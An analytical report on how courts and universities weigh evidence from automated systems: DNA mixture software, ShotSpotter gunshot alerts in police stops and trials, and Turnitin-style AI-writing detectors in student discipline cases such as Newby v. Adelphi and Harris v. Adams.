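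The reliability ruling concerned one laboratory's use of STRmix, not the program in general. STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* describes an earlier example, a 2016 New York murder case in which the judge excluded STRmix results because the state police laboratory had not validated the program internally. Analysts had borrowed settings from other laboratories. Cybergenetics, which makes the competing program TrueAllele, reported in *New York judge again precludes STRmix from Hillary trial* (2016) that TrueAllele had reached a different result, having examined more than a hundred items and found nothing to connect Hillary to the DNA evidence.

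Prosecutors in *Johnston* relied on more than the size of the ratio when they argued for admitting the comforter evidence. They said that finding the child's DNA mixed with Johnston's semen, on the bed where she said the abuse took place, made her account more likely. This argument has some force, since the absence of any such mixture might well have helped the defense. But the mixture would also be unsurprising on a family's bedding if no abuse had occurred. Semen can remain on fabric for years, and Monica's DNA was apparently in all six stains too. To judge how strongly the finding supported the accusation, a juror would need to know how much more often such mixtures turn up after abuse than in ordinary family life. The government's own experts agreed that the results could not show how or when the DNA got there, or in what order.

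Scientists can sometimes calculate a likelihood ratio for the activity itself, using experiments on how DNA transfers and persists. Hausman and colleagues acknowledge that American laboratories mostly lack the data and training to do this. They argue that an expert who can't address the activity should ordinarily not give the ratio for the source either. This seems too strict as a general rule, because in many cases the only dispute is whose DNA it is, and an innocent route for the DNA may be far-fetched. Their argument is much more persuasive when the DNA is on an object that the accused and the complainant both used at home. The government appealed to the Second Circuit, where the case was still pending in December 2025.

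## Gunshot detection alerts in police stops and trials

A gunshot detection alert gives the time and place of a sound but, unlike the output of DNA software, doesn't point to a particular suspect, so police and prosecutors have to link someone to the sound by other means. The main American rulings involve ShotSpotter, which dozens of cities use. It dates from 1996, and the California company that sells it renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023.

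### From a bang to an alert

ShotSpotter's microphones sit in boxes on telephone poles and pick up short, sharp noises. In *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025), a suit over a police shooting, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that each sensor records the time of a noise from a GPS clock and sends it to a central server. The server calculates where the noise came from by comparing arrival times. Sound travels about 343 meters a second, so if one sensor picks up a bang half a second before another, the source was about 170 meters closer to the first. The points on a map that fit that description form a curve. A third sensor gives a second curve. The source should be where the two curves cross, and extra sensors provide a check on that location.

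This works if the sound reached every sensor in a straight line. In a city, it may reach some of them only after bouncing off a building. If the echo arrives a tenth of a second later than the direct sound would have, the source will seem about 34 meters farther from that sensor than it was.

Software also tries to separate gunfire from noises such as fireworks. According to a concurring opinion by Pennsylvania Supreme Court Justice Wecht (2023) in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, an employee in California then listens to the recording, looks at its waveform and decides whether it was a gunshot. If so, the employee alerts the local police, and can add that the weapon seemed fully automatic or that there was more than one shooter. This all happens less than a minute after the shot, so the final decision to send an alert is a quick human judgment. A Pittsburgh detective testified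 in *Weeden* that reviewers sometimes make mistakes and that officers have responded to gunshots that never happened.

A gunshot alert can lead to two kinds of document. The Investigative Lead Summary is more or less a printout of the original alert, with a map, the audio files and a page of warnings. For a detailed forensic report, an analyst reviews the recordings and may change the number, timing or location of the shots by hand. According to *When Technology Testifies* (Mazzone, 2025), these reports don't usually show which parts came from the computer and which from the analyst.

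### What the accuracy figures measure

Reviews in three cities suggest that most alerts do not lead police to evidence of a shooting. Hall (2026) reports the figures in *Pa. Supreme Court rules in case centered on controversial gunshot surveillance system*. Chicago's inspector general found that 91% of alerts did not lead officers to any evidence of a gun crime. The city shut its system down in 2024. New York City's comptroller found that between 8% and 20% of alerts resulted in confirmed shootings. The ACLU of Massachusetts reviewed Boston police records and found that nearly 70% of alerts led officers to no evidence of gunfire.

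These figures show how often police found something. They are often taken as rates of false alerts, but police can easily miss a real shooting. In *Weeden*, officers searched the location ShotSpotter gave and found no shell casings or other physical evidence of gunfire. They knew the alert was probably right because two women had meanwhile driven to a police station in a car with two apparent bullet holes. If the women had driven home instead, the alert would have seemed to lead to nothing.

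At 2:32 a.m. on March 24, 2015, ShotSpotter recorded five gunshots from a murder in Springfield, Massachusetts. The victim, Kenneth Lopez, lay in an alley for more than thirty hours before a resident found his body. The system's automatic location was 200 to 300 yards from the body, and the killer had used a revolver, which keeps its spent casings in the cylinder. An officer who carefully searched the reported location that night might have found nothing.

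In Boston, according to Hall, fireworks accounted for 10% of alerts and other city noises, such as backfiring vehicles, balloons and garbage trucks, for 16%. About 30% of alerts had evidence of gunfire, and the other 44% were never explained. The share of false alerts could therefore have been anywhere from 26%, if all the unexplained alerts were gunfire, to 70%, if none were. Even at 26%, about one alert in four would have sent police to look for a gunman when there wasn't one.

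SoundThinking has advertised an accuracy rate of 97%, but this figure counts an alert as correct unless police report a mistake to the company. Suppose police respond to 1,000 alerts, find evidence of gunfire after 100 of them, and report 30 errors. The accuracy rate would be 97% whether the other 870 alerts were all gunshots or all firecrackers. An officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell what set off the alert and has little reason to file a report.

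Police are more likely to notice when a gunshot detection system misses a shooting than when it reports one that didn't happen, because a missed shooting may leave a victim or prompt a 911 call. The ACLU's *Commonwealth v. Foster Amicus Brief* (2024) argues that the company's accuracy claims concern missed shootings, not false alerts. Someone stopped by police because of an alert needs to know how often alerts are false.

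Testing the system on known sounds would give a much clearer answer. Researchers could fire guns at recorded times and places, then count how many shots the system detected and measure how far off its locations were. To measure false positives, they would also have to set off firecrackers and make other loud noises, without telling the reviewers which sounds were gunshots. A federally funded field trial took place in Redwood City, California, in the 1990s, but a test that old is weak evidence about today's software and reviewers. The Innocence Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024) argues that ShotSpotter has never had a proper test, which would have to match the conditions of real use and be run by people with no stake in the result.

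Testimony from the company's staff supports this, at least for the period up to 2018. SoundThinking guaranteed that the system would locate 80% of detectable shootings to within 25 meters, but a company manager testified in 2017 that no outsider had validated this guarantee. The guarantee also excludes shootings that aren't "detectable". According to warnings on the company's summaries, sensors may miss shots from small-caliber guns, shots in enclosed spaces, and shots whose sound is blocked.

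### Stopping the person nearest the sound

At about 2 a.m. on September 17, 2019, Pittsburgh officer Nathan Powers received an alert for a single gunshot near 1439 Hoffman Street. On his way there he received another for four more shots at the same place. He testified that he arrived 10 to 15 seconds later. Jamar Foster was sitting beside Tiffany Towns in a parked car with its headlights on. Powers saw nobody else on the street. Foster got out and walked toward a house while Towns moved around in the car, apparently reaching for things such as her purse. Powers ordered Foster to come back. When he kept walking, officers drew their guns and handcuffed him on the ground.

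Foster turned out to be drunk, and his license was suspended. A judge convicted him of driving offenses and sentenced him to up to sixty days in jail. The arrest also violated his parole in an earlier case, and Foster went back to prison for nearly two years, his lawyer told TribLive.

To stop Foster legally, Powers needed reasonable suspicion, the least demanding of the usual standards. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled five to two in May 2026 that he had it. Dougherty (2026), writing for the majority in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, relied on the alerts, the late hour, how quickly Powers arrived, the fact that no one else was around, and what Foster and Towns did when they saw the police. He wrote that none of these alone "may be sufficient", but together they were. The majority refused to count the neighborhood's alleged reputation for crime. Powers had testified only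 that the area had been a "hot spot" in the past.

Foster wanted the court to treat an alert like an anonymous tip, which cannot justify a stop on its own. Prosecutors replied that a tipster may be lying out of malice and that ShotSpotter has no such motive. That's true, but an alert never describes a suspect, as anonymous callers often do. Dougherty thought the comparison an unnecessary complication and did not rule on it.

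The majority also didn't have to consider how often alerts are false. Nobody had offered evidence on this at the hearing on whether to suppress the evidence from the stop, so both the majority and the main dissent assumed the shots were real. That assumption matters because the probability that the person stopped fired a gun is the probability that the alert was real, multiplied by the probability that this person was the shooter if it was. The table assumes that an officer finds two people, each equally likely to have fired. The last column also assumes an even chance that the shooter was somebody out of sight.

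| Share of alerts that are real | Basis | Shooter is one of the two | Even chance that the shooter is out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | Chicago, if every alert without evidence was false | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | Boston, if every alert without evidence was false | 15% | 8% |
| 74% | Boston, if only alerts with another known cause were false | 37% | 19% |
| 100% | The assumption in *Foster* | 50% | 25% |

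Courts avoid attaching a number to reasonable suspicion, but a one-in-three chance was enough for an arrest in the Supreme Court's cocaine case, so 37% should be enough for a stop, and 2% almost certainly should not be. A court that doesn't ask about false alerts can't tell which of those two percentages is closer to the truth. The odds in Foster's case were probably better than for a typical alert because two alerts came from one address within moments, although firecrackers also tend to go off in bursts.

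Donohue (2026), dissenting in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, complained that the court had agreed to decide how much weight closeness to an alert should carry and then avoided the question. She saw nothing furtive in a passenger reaching for her purse, or evasive in a driver walking from a parked car to a house at two in the morning. Without those facts, the stop rested on Foster being near the reported location soon after the alert. Donohue accepted that this could sometimes be enough, since someone alone in a field just after a gunshot very likely fired it, though someone in a crowded concert venue probably did not. The inference weakens with time and distance, and she thought the majority had exaggerated how close Foster was in both.

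Powers testified that ShotSpotter takes 30 to 45 seconds to process a shot and send an alert. He then had to travel to the scene, so he saw Foster at least 40 to 60 seconds after the last shot. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 200 feet in 45 seconds, and a car could have left or arrived in that time. Powers also said the reported address is accurate to within 80 to 100 feet. A circle with a 100-foot radius covers about seven-tenths of an acre, which can include quite a few houses on a dense city block. Powers could not rule out that the shots had come from the next block, and he did not say whether anyone was there.

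Dougherty answered that a minute is a very prompt response and that courts can't demand scientific certainty. Both points are fair, but the majority also wrote that Foster was at the "precise location" of the alerts, which the officer's testimony contradicts. Donohue's complaint about the lack of guidance is also justified, because *Foster* doesn't settle whether police may stop a person who is alone near an alert and does nothing unusual. Other courts have come close to allowing such stops. Dougherty cites a 2021 federal appeals ruling on a case in which officers arrived within a minute and a half and found only the suspect.

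The alerts in *Foster* seem to have correctly reported gunfire and its location. According to the criminal complaint, officers found spent casings beside the car and a matching pistol in Towns's bag, and Towns told them she had fired it by accident. She pleaded guilty to carrying a gun without a license. The court could not use any of this to justify the stop, because officers learned it afterward. If Towns was telling the truth, the alerts were accurate, but the man police held at gunpoint had not fired a shot.

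### From support to proof at trial

A prosecutor at trial has to prove every fact that the law requires for a conviction. Judges have been fairly relaxed about ShotSpotter evidence when other evidence proves the same fact, and more cautious when none does. Mazzone describes several examples. In *J.A.R. v. State*, a 2023 Florida case, officers who received an alert used live surveillance cameras to find the defendant, who had a gun and a magazine in his pocket. The appeals court approved the use of the ShotSpotter recording, which was accompanied by testimony from a company expert who had appeared in about seventy cases. In 2020, a Louisiana court allowed a non-expert investigator to explain ShotSpotter evidence because prosecutors were using it only to support other proof.

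In *People v. Hardy* (2021), by contrast, a California appeals court reversed a conviction because of how ShotSpotter evidence was admitted. Prosecutors had to show that the defendant had fired a semi-automatic weapon. Officers had heard the shooting but could not identify the gun, and they remembered six "and possibly seven" shots. The ShotSpotter recording had seven distinct sounds in quick succession. Many revolvers hold six rounds, so seven rapid shots are good evidence of a semi-automatic, whereas six shots and an echo would be much weaker evidence. The trial judge first indicated that the recording could be used only to support the officers' testimony, then admitted it without explanation. The recording was the "strongest and only unambiguous evidence" on the type of gun, and the jury had heard nothing about the system's margin of error or how the company trains its staff.

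This distinction makes sense, because a mistake matters less when other evidence would have led to the same verdict. It also lets an appeals court uphold a conviction without deciding whether the ShotSpotter evidence was reliable, as happened in the Springfield murder case, *Commonwealth v. Lee Manuel Rios* (FindLaw). Three days after Lopez's death, the police department asked the company for a forensic report. The analyst, Ronald Cayabyab, removed what he took to be echoes and recalculated the location of the five shots, which changed from a spot at least two hundred yards away to the address where the body lay. The company would not disclose the calculations, and an electrical engineer later swore that the report did not contain enough information for anyone to check its accuracy.

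Cayabyab may well have been right, since echoes do cause errors of this kind, but the weight of his report depends on whether he knew where the body was. The Innocence Project says that police had given him information that could bias his result, and his cross-examination suggested that he might have had undocumented conversations with them. An analyst who knows the expected answer can, even in good faith, reach it through choices about which sounds to discard. If Cayabyab would have placed the shots at the alley regardless of where they came from, his report had a likelihood ratio of 1 and added no evidence beyond the discovery of the body. A second analyst who did not know about the alley could easily have settled the question by repeating the analysis.

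The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld Lee Manuel Rios's murder conviction in 2025. It rejected the arguments that his lawyer should have hired an expert and that the company manager's 2017 testimony was new evidence. The court pointed out that a bullet lay a few feet from the body and that the case against Rios was overwhelming without ShotSpotter. He had confessed to several people, one of whom had recorded him. It's hard to imagine a different verdict, but the ruling is poor support for using the same kind of reprocessing in a closer case.

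The key question in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* was whether one recorded sound was a gunshot. In April 2016, a police officer in Rochester, New York, fired four times at Silvon Simmons and hit him three times. The officer said Simmons had fired first, but Simmons said he had no gun. ShotSpotter's recordings contained five bangs, one at 9:09:35 p.m. and four in quick succession starting about two seconds later. If the first was a gunshot, it strongly supported the officer's account. But the system had originally reported only three noises and classified them as a helicopter. A company employee, Paul Greene, later reclassified the sounds as gunshots.

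Prosecutors charged Simmons with attempted murder, and a jury acquitted him of everything except possessing a weapon. The judge threw out that conviction, partly because Greene had given an expert opinion without a hearing on whether he should be allowed to. Simmons then sued. The judge in the civil trial let the jury hear the recordings but barred Greene from giving an opinion that they contained gunshots. The jury found for the police, and the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in June 2025. The court reasoned that the recordings were relevant if they made a fifth shot somewhat more likely, and that jurors could decide for themselves what they heard. The jurors also had other evidence, including a gun near where Simmons fell, with a spent casing in the chamber.

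The ruling is narrow. It has no force as precedent, and the appeals court would have intervened only if the trial judge had been "arbitrary and irrational". The judge had also excluded ShotSpotter's classification of the noise as gunfire, which is what distinguishes the system from a microphone. *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, a piece on the company's website by Dooher and the chief executive, Ralph Clark, greatly overstates the decision by calling it a "sharp, unambiguous ruling" that vindicates the technology.

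Excluding an expert whose error rate is unknown is reasonable, but jurors must then classify the recorded sound themselves, and their error rate is no better known. The Pittsburgh detective in *Weeden* said that the company's reviewers have hundreds of hours of training in telling gunshots from firecrackers, while the Rochester jurors had to do it without any.

### Cross-examining the reviewer

In *Weeden*, two women told police that Angelo Weeden had blocked their car and that they heard four shots as they drove away. Weeden's witnesses said he was with them at the time. Prosecutors gave the jury a ShotSpotter summary that reported two gunshots at the scene. A detective who had not worked on the case explained the summary, but he did not know whether anyone at ShotSpotter had reviewed the alert. The jury convicted Weeden, who received 10 to 20 years in prison.

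Weeden argued that he had a constitutional right to question whoever had prepared the summary. That depended on whether the summary was testimonial, meaning that it was made to establish facts for a prosecution. Todd (2023), writing for the majority in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Angelo Weeden*, held that it was not. The system had collected the data within seconds to help police respond to an emergency, which is also the purpose of a 911 call. The company had printed the summary more than six months later, but Todd compared this to copying a recording of a 911 call. The court left open whether output with no human input could be testimonial.

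Wecht agreed that US Supreme Court precedent required this result but considered it unfair. He pointed out that a human reviewer had decided which sounds were gunshots, so there was someone for Weeden to question. The lower courts had thought there was nobody because a computer had produced the summary. The women had heard four shots, but the summary contained recordings of three sounds, with two labelled as shots, and nobody at the trial could explain the difference.

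The document's own warnings strengthen Wecht's argument. According to them, it should be used only for "initial investigative purposes" and corroborated with evidence such as shell casings and witness statements. Prosecutors had witnesses but no casings. Despite these warnings, Wecht notes, the company was advertising these summaries to prosecutors as litigation support.

Unlike the detective, a reviewer could explain how they distinguish gunshots from other noises, what they might have heard in the third recording, and how often they are wrong. They could do this even though they probably wouldn't remember a decision they made in a few seconds many months earlier.

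Courts elsewhere may not follow *Weeden*. An Illinois appeals court held in 2022 that a trial judge had wrongly admitted a ShotSpotter summary, although prosecutors had conceded that the summary was testimonial. The comparison with a 911 call is also much less convincing for a forensic report, which an analyst prepares after the emergency, often at the request of investigators. The analyst in *Rios* did testify, and he agreed under cross-examination that he had "manually selected some of the data" and reprocessed it by a method that he would not disclose.

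## AI-writing detectors in university discipline

When software flags an essay as machine-written, the only thing to examine is the essay, which the lecturer and the student have usually both read already. The software adds a number, but nothing in the text will show for certain whether that number is right. A gunshot alert, by contrast, comes with a recording that other people can replay.

Many universities get their AI-writing scores from Turnitin, an American company that checked essays for plagiarism long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Turnitin now shows its plagiarism and AI-detection results in one report, so it is easy to treat them as the same kind of evidence.

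### Matching text and estimated authorship

The older tool produces a similarity score, the percentage of an essay that matches other documents in Turnitin's collection. A student can get a high score without plagiarizing, because properly quoted passages match too. But anyone can compare a matching passage with its source to see whether the student copied it, and after that check the software's reliability hardly matters.

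The AI-writing score comes from a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories. AI-written essays are mostly new text, so there is no source to compare them with. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out that detectors cannot provide evidence for their results, so nobody can cross-check them. Turnitin explains in its guide to the AI tool that the AI score is independent of the similarity score. An essay could match nothing and still get an AI score of 100%. Under the University of Liverpool's *Guidance for using AI detection tool in Turnitin*, markers must treat the AI score as less reliable than the similarity score and can never base a misconduct case on it alone.

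To train a classifier, a company feeds it large numbers of texts labeled as human or machine-written and adjusts it until it sorts most of them correctly. This can work because language models write by repeatedly picking a likely next word, while people are less predictable. Some detectors measure predictability directly, using a statistic called perplexity:

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

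Each *p* is the probability that a language model assigned to one of the text's *n* words, based on the words before it. If every word had a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5, and at one in fifty it is 50. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text, but writing by someone who has a small English vocabulary or follows the standard formula for a lab report can also be easy to predict.

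Turnitin's model learns statistical patterns from AI text and real academic writing, rather than relying on perplexity or any other single measure. The company accepts that it can't always explain an individual prediction, so there may be no one who can tell a student why the model flagged a particular sentence.

### What a score of 100% means

Turnitin's model gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account. Sentences above a threshold count as AI-written, and the essay's score is the percentage of assessed sentences that do. A score of 100% therefore means that every assessed sentence was over the threshold, not that there is a 100% chance that a machine wrote the essay.

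Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two essays have 40 sentences each. If every sentence in the first essay scores 0.6, that essay gets 100%. If 20 sentences in the second score 0.99 and the other 20 score 0.1, it gets only 50%, although the model has found much stronger signs of AI in it.

Forty flagged sentences are not 40 independent pieces of evidence, because they usually have the same author and style. If the model misclassified one, it may have misclassified all of them for the same reason. Turnitin warns that in essays of only a few hundred words, the result will be mostly "all or nothing" and the model can flag a mixture of human and AI writing as entirely AI.

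Since July 2024, Turnitin has replaced scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk to avoid false positives, according to its release notes, *AI writing detection model*. The notes also list several updates to the model. After an update, Turnitin rescores an old essay only if someone resubmits it, so an essay resubmitted before a hearing might get a different score from the original.

### Choosing between two kinds of mistake

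Whoever sets a detector's threshold decides how many false accusations to risk to catch more AI writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured this trade-off with 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by each of four AI models. Raising the threshold of one commercial detector, Originality.ai, from 0.1 to 0.9 cut its false-positive rate from 0.27% to 0.11%, a difference of about three passages. It also raised the share of Claude Opus 4 passages the detector missed from 30% to 42%.

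For another detector, GPTZero, moving the threshold made almost no difference, so nearly all its scores must have been close to 0 or 1. A score of 0.95 from such a detector may give little more information than a yes-or-no flag.

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first decide the highest false-positive rate it can accept, then adjust the detector's threshold to stay under that cap and see how much AI text it still catches. With a cap of 0.01%, Pangram, the best-performing detector, missed only about 1% of passages from most of the AI models. But the test had only 1,992 human passages, so meeting that cap meant flagging none of them.

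Turnitin says it aims to give fewer than 1% of fully human-written documents an AI score of 20% or more, and accepts that it will miss some AI writing as a result. If it labels half of a document as AI, the true share could be as high as 65%. Before each update, Turnitin tests the model on more than 700,000 academic papers written before ChatGPT. The test is sensible and the sample is very large, but Turnitin is testing its own product.

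### How often current detectors are wrong

The table compares results from Jabarian and Imas, at a threshold of 0.5, with a June 2026 test by the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch used 495 passages by well-known writers and had three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) write new ones. The models wrote some from a basic prompt and others after seeing five passages by a real author whose style they had to imitate.

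| Detector | Human text flagged, 2025 | AI text missed, 2025 (range across models) | Human text flagged, 2026 | Basic AI text missed, 2026 | Imitations missed, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 4% | 0% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (free, open-source) | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

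The better commercial detectors rarely flag human writing of this kind as AI. The free one is useless because it flags nearly everything. Even a detector that made no errors in 495 passages could still have a true false-positive rate of about 0.6%, or somewhat more because Epoch took five passages from each author. Originality.ai looked second safest in 2025, behind Pangram, but flagged 10% of the human fiction in 2026.

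Neither study used student essays or tested Turnitin. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) come closer to the university setting in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero and Pangram on the essays in nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program in public policy. Applicants up to 2022 had almost no opportunity to use ChatGPT, so nearly every flag on their essays must have been false. GPTZero gave a high-confidence "AI" verdict to between 0.1% and 0.3% of these essays, depending on the year. Pangram wrongly labeled 0.1% or fewer as "AI".

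An institution's definition of a flag mattered more than which of the two detectors it used. Both can label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. When Isley and colleagues included Pangram's mixed verdicts, the share of innocent applicants with at least one flagged essay rose from 0.2–0.5% to 6–12%. A university that buys a detector because of its low error rate, then disciplines students for mixed verdicts, is relying on an error rate that doesn't account for those verdicts.

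Small error rates also add up over a degree. If a student writes 40 essays and each has a 0.2% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is about 8%. At 1% per essay it is about 33%. These figures assume that errors happen at random. If they don't, most students will face a lower risk and a few will face a much higher one.

Students can evade some detectors by disguising AI text. Jabarian and Imas ran AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to sound human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the long ones. In Epoch's test, the detectors missed 24% to 29% of imitations of scientific writing. Such evasion is unfair to students who cheat less skillfully, but a flag can remain strong evidence even when a detector misses many AI passages. If sensitivity falls from 97% to 50% and the false-positive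 rate stays at 0.2%, the likelihood ratio falls from 485 to 250.

### Second-language, edited and autistic writing

The best-known criticism of AI detectors comes from a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, who gave seven detectors essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors wrongly labeled a large proportion of these essays as AI-generated but rarely made this mistake with native speakers' texts. Nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

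Concern about this bias still influences policy and is among the reasons given in the University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025). Chambers and Kelley report that Turnitin responded to the 2023 study by saying its own detector showed a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, which it doesn't score. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. Applicants to a competitive master's program probably write better English than many undergraduates, but the finding is still good evidence that the 2023 figures do not describe today's leading commercial detectors.

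Those figures may still describe free detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that non-native English speakers had sent to Wordvice, an editing company where one of the three researchers works. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false-positive rate ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers also compared each manuscript with its human-edited version. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The writers and arguments were the same, so those detectors were responding to style. A student who gets legitimate help from a tutor could become more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on the software.

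Evidence on autistic writers is thinner. Chambers and Kelley collected about 60,000 Reddit posts from forums for autistic people and from general forums, and ran them through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because the detector is so old, the result is weak evidence about the one that flagged an autistic student's essay at Adelphi University in 2024.

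### *Newby v. Adelphi University*

FindLaw's *Newby v. Adelphi University* reproduces the court decision in the case of Orion Newby, who started at Adelphi in August 2024 in a program that gives autistic students extra support. In November, with help from one of the program's tutors, Newby wrote an essay for a course on world civilization. Professor Micah Oelze gave it a zero and reported Newby for using AI, based on a Turnitin score of 100%. Oelze's report also noted that Newby denied using AI to write the essay but said he had used Grammarly, a writing tool.

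That admission, if Newby made it, is ambiguous. Turnitin says that its detector usually doesn't flag Grammarly's spelling and grammar corrections, but probably will flag text from Grammarly's generative features, such as paraphrasing.

Newby objected in writing. His parents had run the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and he reported that both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. On December 3, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified him that Oelze had found him responsible and that he had to attend a plagiarism workshop. But the next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected Lacombe's team to "make their own decision". Newby appealed to Lacombe, who refused two days later, saying the faculty members who had reviewed the case found Oelze's evidence good enough.

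Newby sued in July 2025 in Nassau County Supreme Court, a New York state trial court. Judges there give private universities broad discretion over discipline. They ask only whether the university followed its own rules closely enough and whether its decision was "arbitrary and capricious", meaning that it had no sound basis in reason or disregarded the facts. They do not decide whether the student cheated.

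Justice Randy Sue Marber ruled for Newby on January 28, 2026. She held that Oelze's email undermined his own accusation, which left the finding and the refused appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason". Adelphi had also broken its own rules. It gave Newby no chance to consult an adviser of his choice. Its code required a meaningful opportunity to be heard and a finding based on the preponderance of the evidence, but Lacombe had not considered the two contrary detector results. Lacombe had also ruled on an appeal against his own determination, which made the right to appeal worthless.

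Marber annulled the finding, canceled the sanction and ordered Adelphi to expunge Newby's record. She denied every request she had not specifically addressed, including one for the return of tuition fees.

The decision is mostly about process. Marber made no finding on Turnitin's accuracy and did not hold that a score alone can never support a sanction. If Oelze had not sent his email, and Adelphi had allowed an adviser, considered the other results and sent the appeal to someone else, a sanction based on the same 100% score might well have been upheld. Her strongest statements on the substance also rely on a generous reading of the email. Oelze suggested that Newby write back to say the essay "was not written with AI", but this was advice on how to contest the finding, and he seemed more surprised by the procedure than doubtful about the essay.

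It is also unclear how much the parents' results should have counted. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test in which some detectors were right about every human text and others were wrong about every one, so a second detector's result could be worth a lot or nothing. A family can also try ten detectors and submit only the two most helpful results. But Adelphi could have asked about this or run more tests itself. Marber faulted Adelphi for not considering the results at all, and considering them is a modest requirement.

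### *Harris v. Adams*

Two juniors at Hingham High School in Massachusetts were accused in December 2023 of using AI to cheat on a history project. The parents of one, identified as RNH, sued and asked a federal court for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before a full trial. *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Levenson, 2024) denied the request.

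Turnitin had flagged this work too, but the teacher did not rely on the flag alone. According to *Court Backs School in AI Cheating Case*, a summary by the law firm Fisher Phillips, she found citations to books that do not exist, including one by "Jane Doe". The document's revision history showed that RNH had spent less than an hour on it, while other students had spent seven to nine hours on similar assignments.

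The revision history could have an innocent explanation, since a student might write elsewhere and paste the text in. The invented books are much harder to explain, because language models are known for making up plausible references and a student working from real books has no reason to. Anyone can also check a false citation without trusting the detector, just as they can check a passage in a similarity report. With this evidence, the school would have had a strong case even without the Turnitin flag.

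Levenson's ruling did not finally decide whether RNH cheated, and the standards differed from those in *Newby*. The sanctions were fairly mild: failing grades on parts of the project, a Saturday detention and exclusion from the National Honor Society. The family argued that the record would hurt RNH's college applications. According to LCW's *Court Upholds Public School's Discipline for Student's AI Use*, the court answered that no one could know whether a particular mark would affect admission, and worried that an injunction would encourage legal challenges to routine discipline. Meyer (2024), in *Judge denies motion for preliminary injunction in AI case involving Hingham student*, quotes Levenson's view that young people are mainly the responsibility of parents, teachers and school officials, "and not of federal judges".

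Because of this deference, a court may review several AI-cheating cases without deciding whether a detector works. A student's best chance to test the evidence is usually at the university, but there may be nobody there who understands it.

Students in England and Wales who have exhausted their university's procedures can take a complaint to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which publishes summaries of some of its cases. The OIA expects the university to prove misconduct. Like Marber, it mainly asks whether the university followed a fair procedure and reached a reasonable decision, and it doesn't re-mark work or overrule academic judgment.

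### Rules against relying on the score alone

Turnitin itself tells instructors not to use the AI score "as the sole basis for action". Universities that use its detector generally have a similar rule. The University of Melbourne's guidance, *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool*, tells staff that a high score is not proof of misconduct and that formulaic writing may trigger a false positive.

Washington State University had such a rule, but accusers did not always follow it. Davis (2026), in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, told instructors that from 2023 to 2025, a third of the AI cases before the university's hearing boards ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector result as evidence. The boards enforced the rule, but only after those students had gone through a hearing. Their findings do not establish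 that the students were innocent.

Davis, the vice provost, announced in the same memo that the university had canceled the detector. He calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about 1,485 false flags among the 148,547 pieces of work it checked in the fall of 2024. His figure is somewhat too high, because the rate applies only to human-written work, but even half as many false flags would mean wrongly suspecting a lot of students.

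Some instructors objected to the cancellation. A post in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* argued that the university had already banned the misuse it was complaining about. Instructors had found the detector helpful for deciding when to compare an essay with a student's earlier work, and they would now have to find AI use without it. This is a fair argument for using a flag as an investigative lead, but it is weakened because a third of the hearing cases failed for lack of any investigation.

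Australian Catholic University dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported later that year that the university had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation, including any case in which the detector's report was the only evidence. Students described having to hand over notes and internet search histories to clear themselves. Dismissing cases that rest only on a flag offers students limited protection if a flag alone can still require them to prove their innocence.

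### Rebutting a bare score

The case for giving detectors more weight is stronger than these policies suggest. A detector with a sensitivity of 97% and a false-positive rate of 0.2%, which is within the range Isley and colleagues found for GPTZero, has a likelihood ratio of 485. AI writing is also common. Scoop's *Turnitin Data Shows Transparency About AI Use Benefits Students And Educators* reports Turnitin's finding that 14.8% of English submissions between October 2025 and February 2026 were at least 80% AI-written. At a base rate of 15%, about 99% of the essays such a detector flagged would be AI-written. Few human witnesses are that reliable, and most panels need only find that misconduct is more likely than not.

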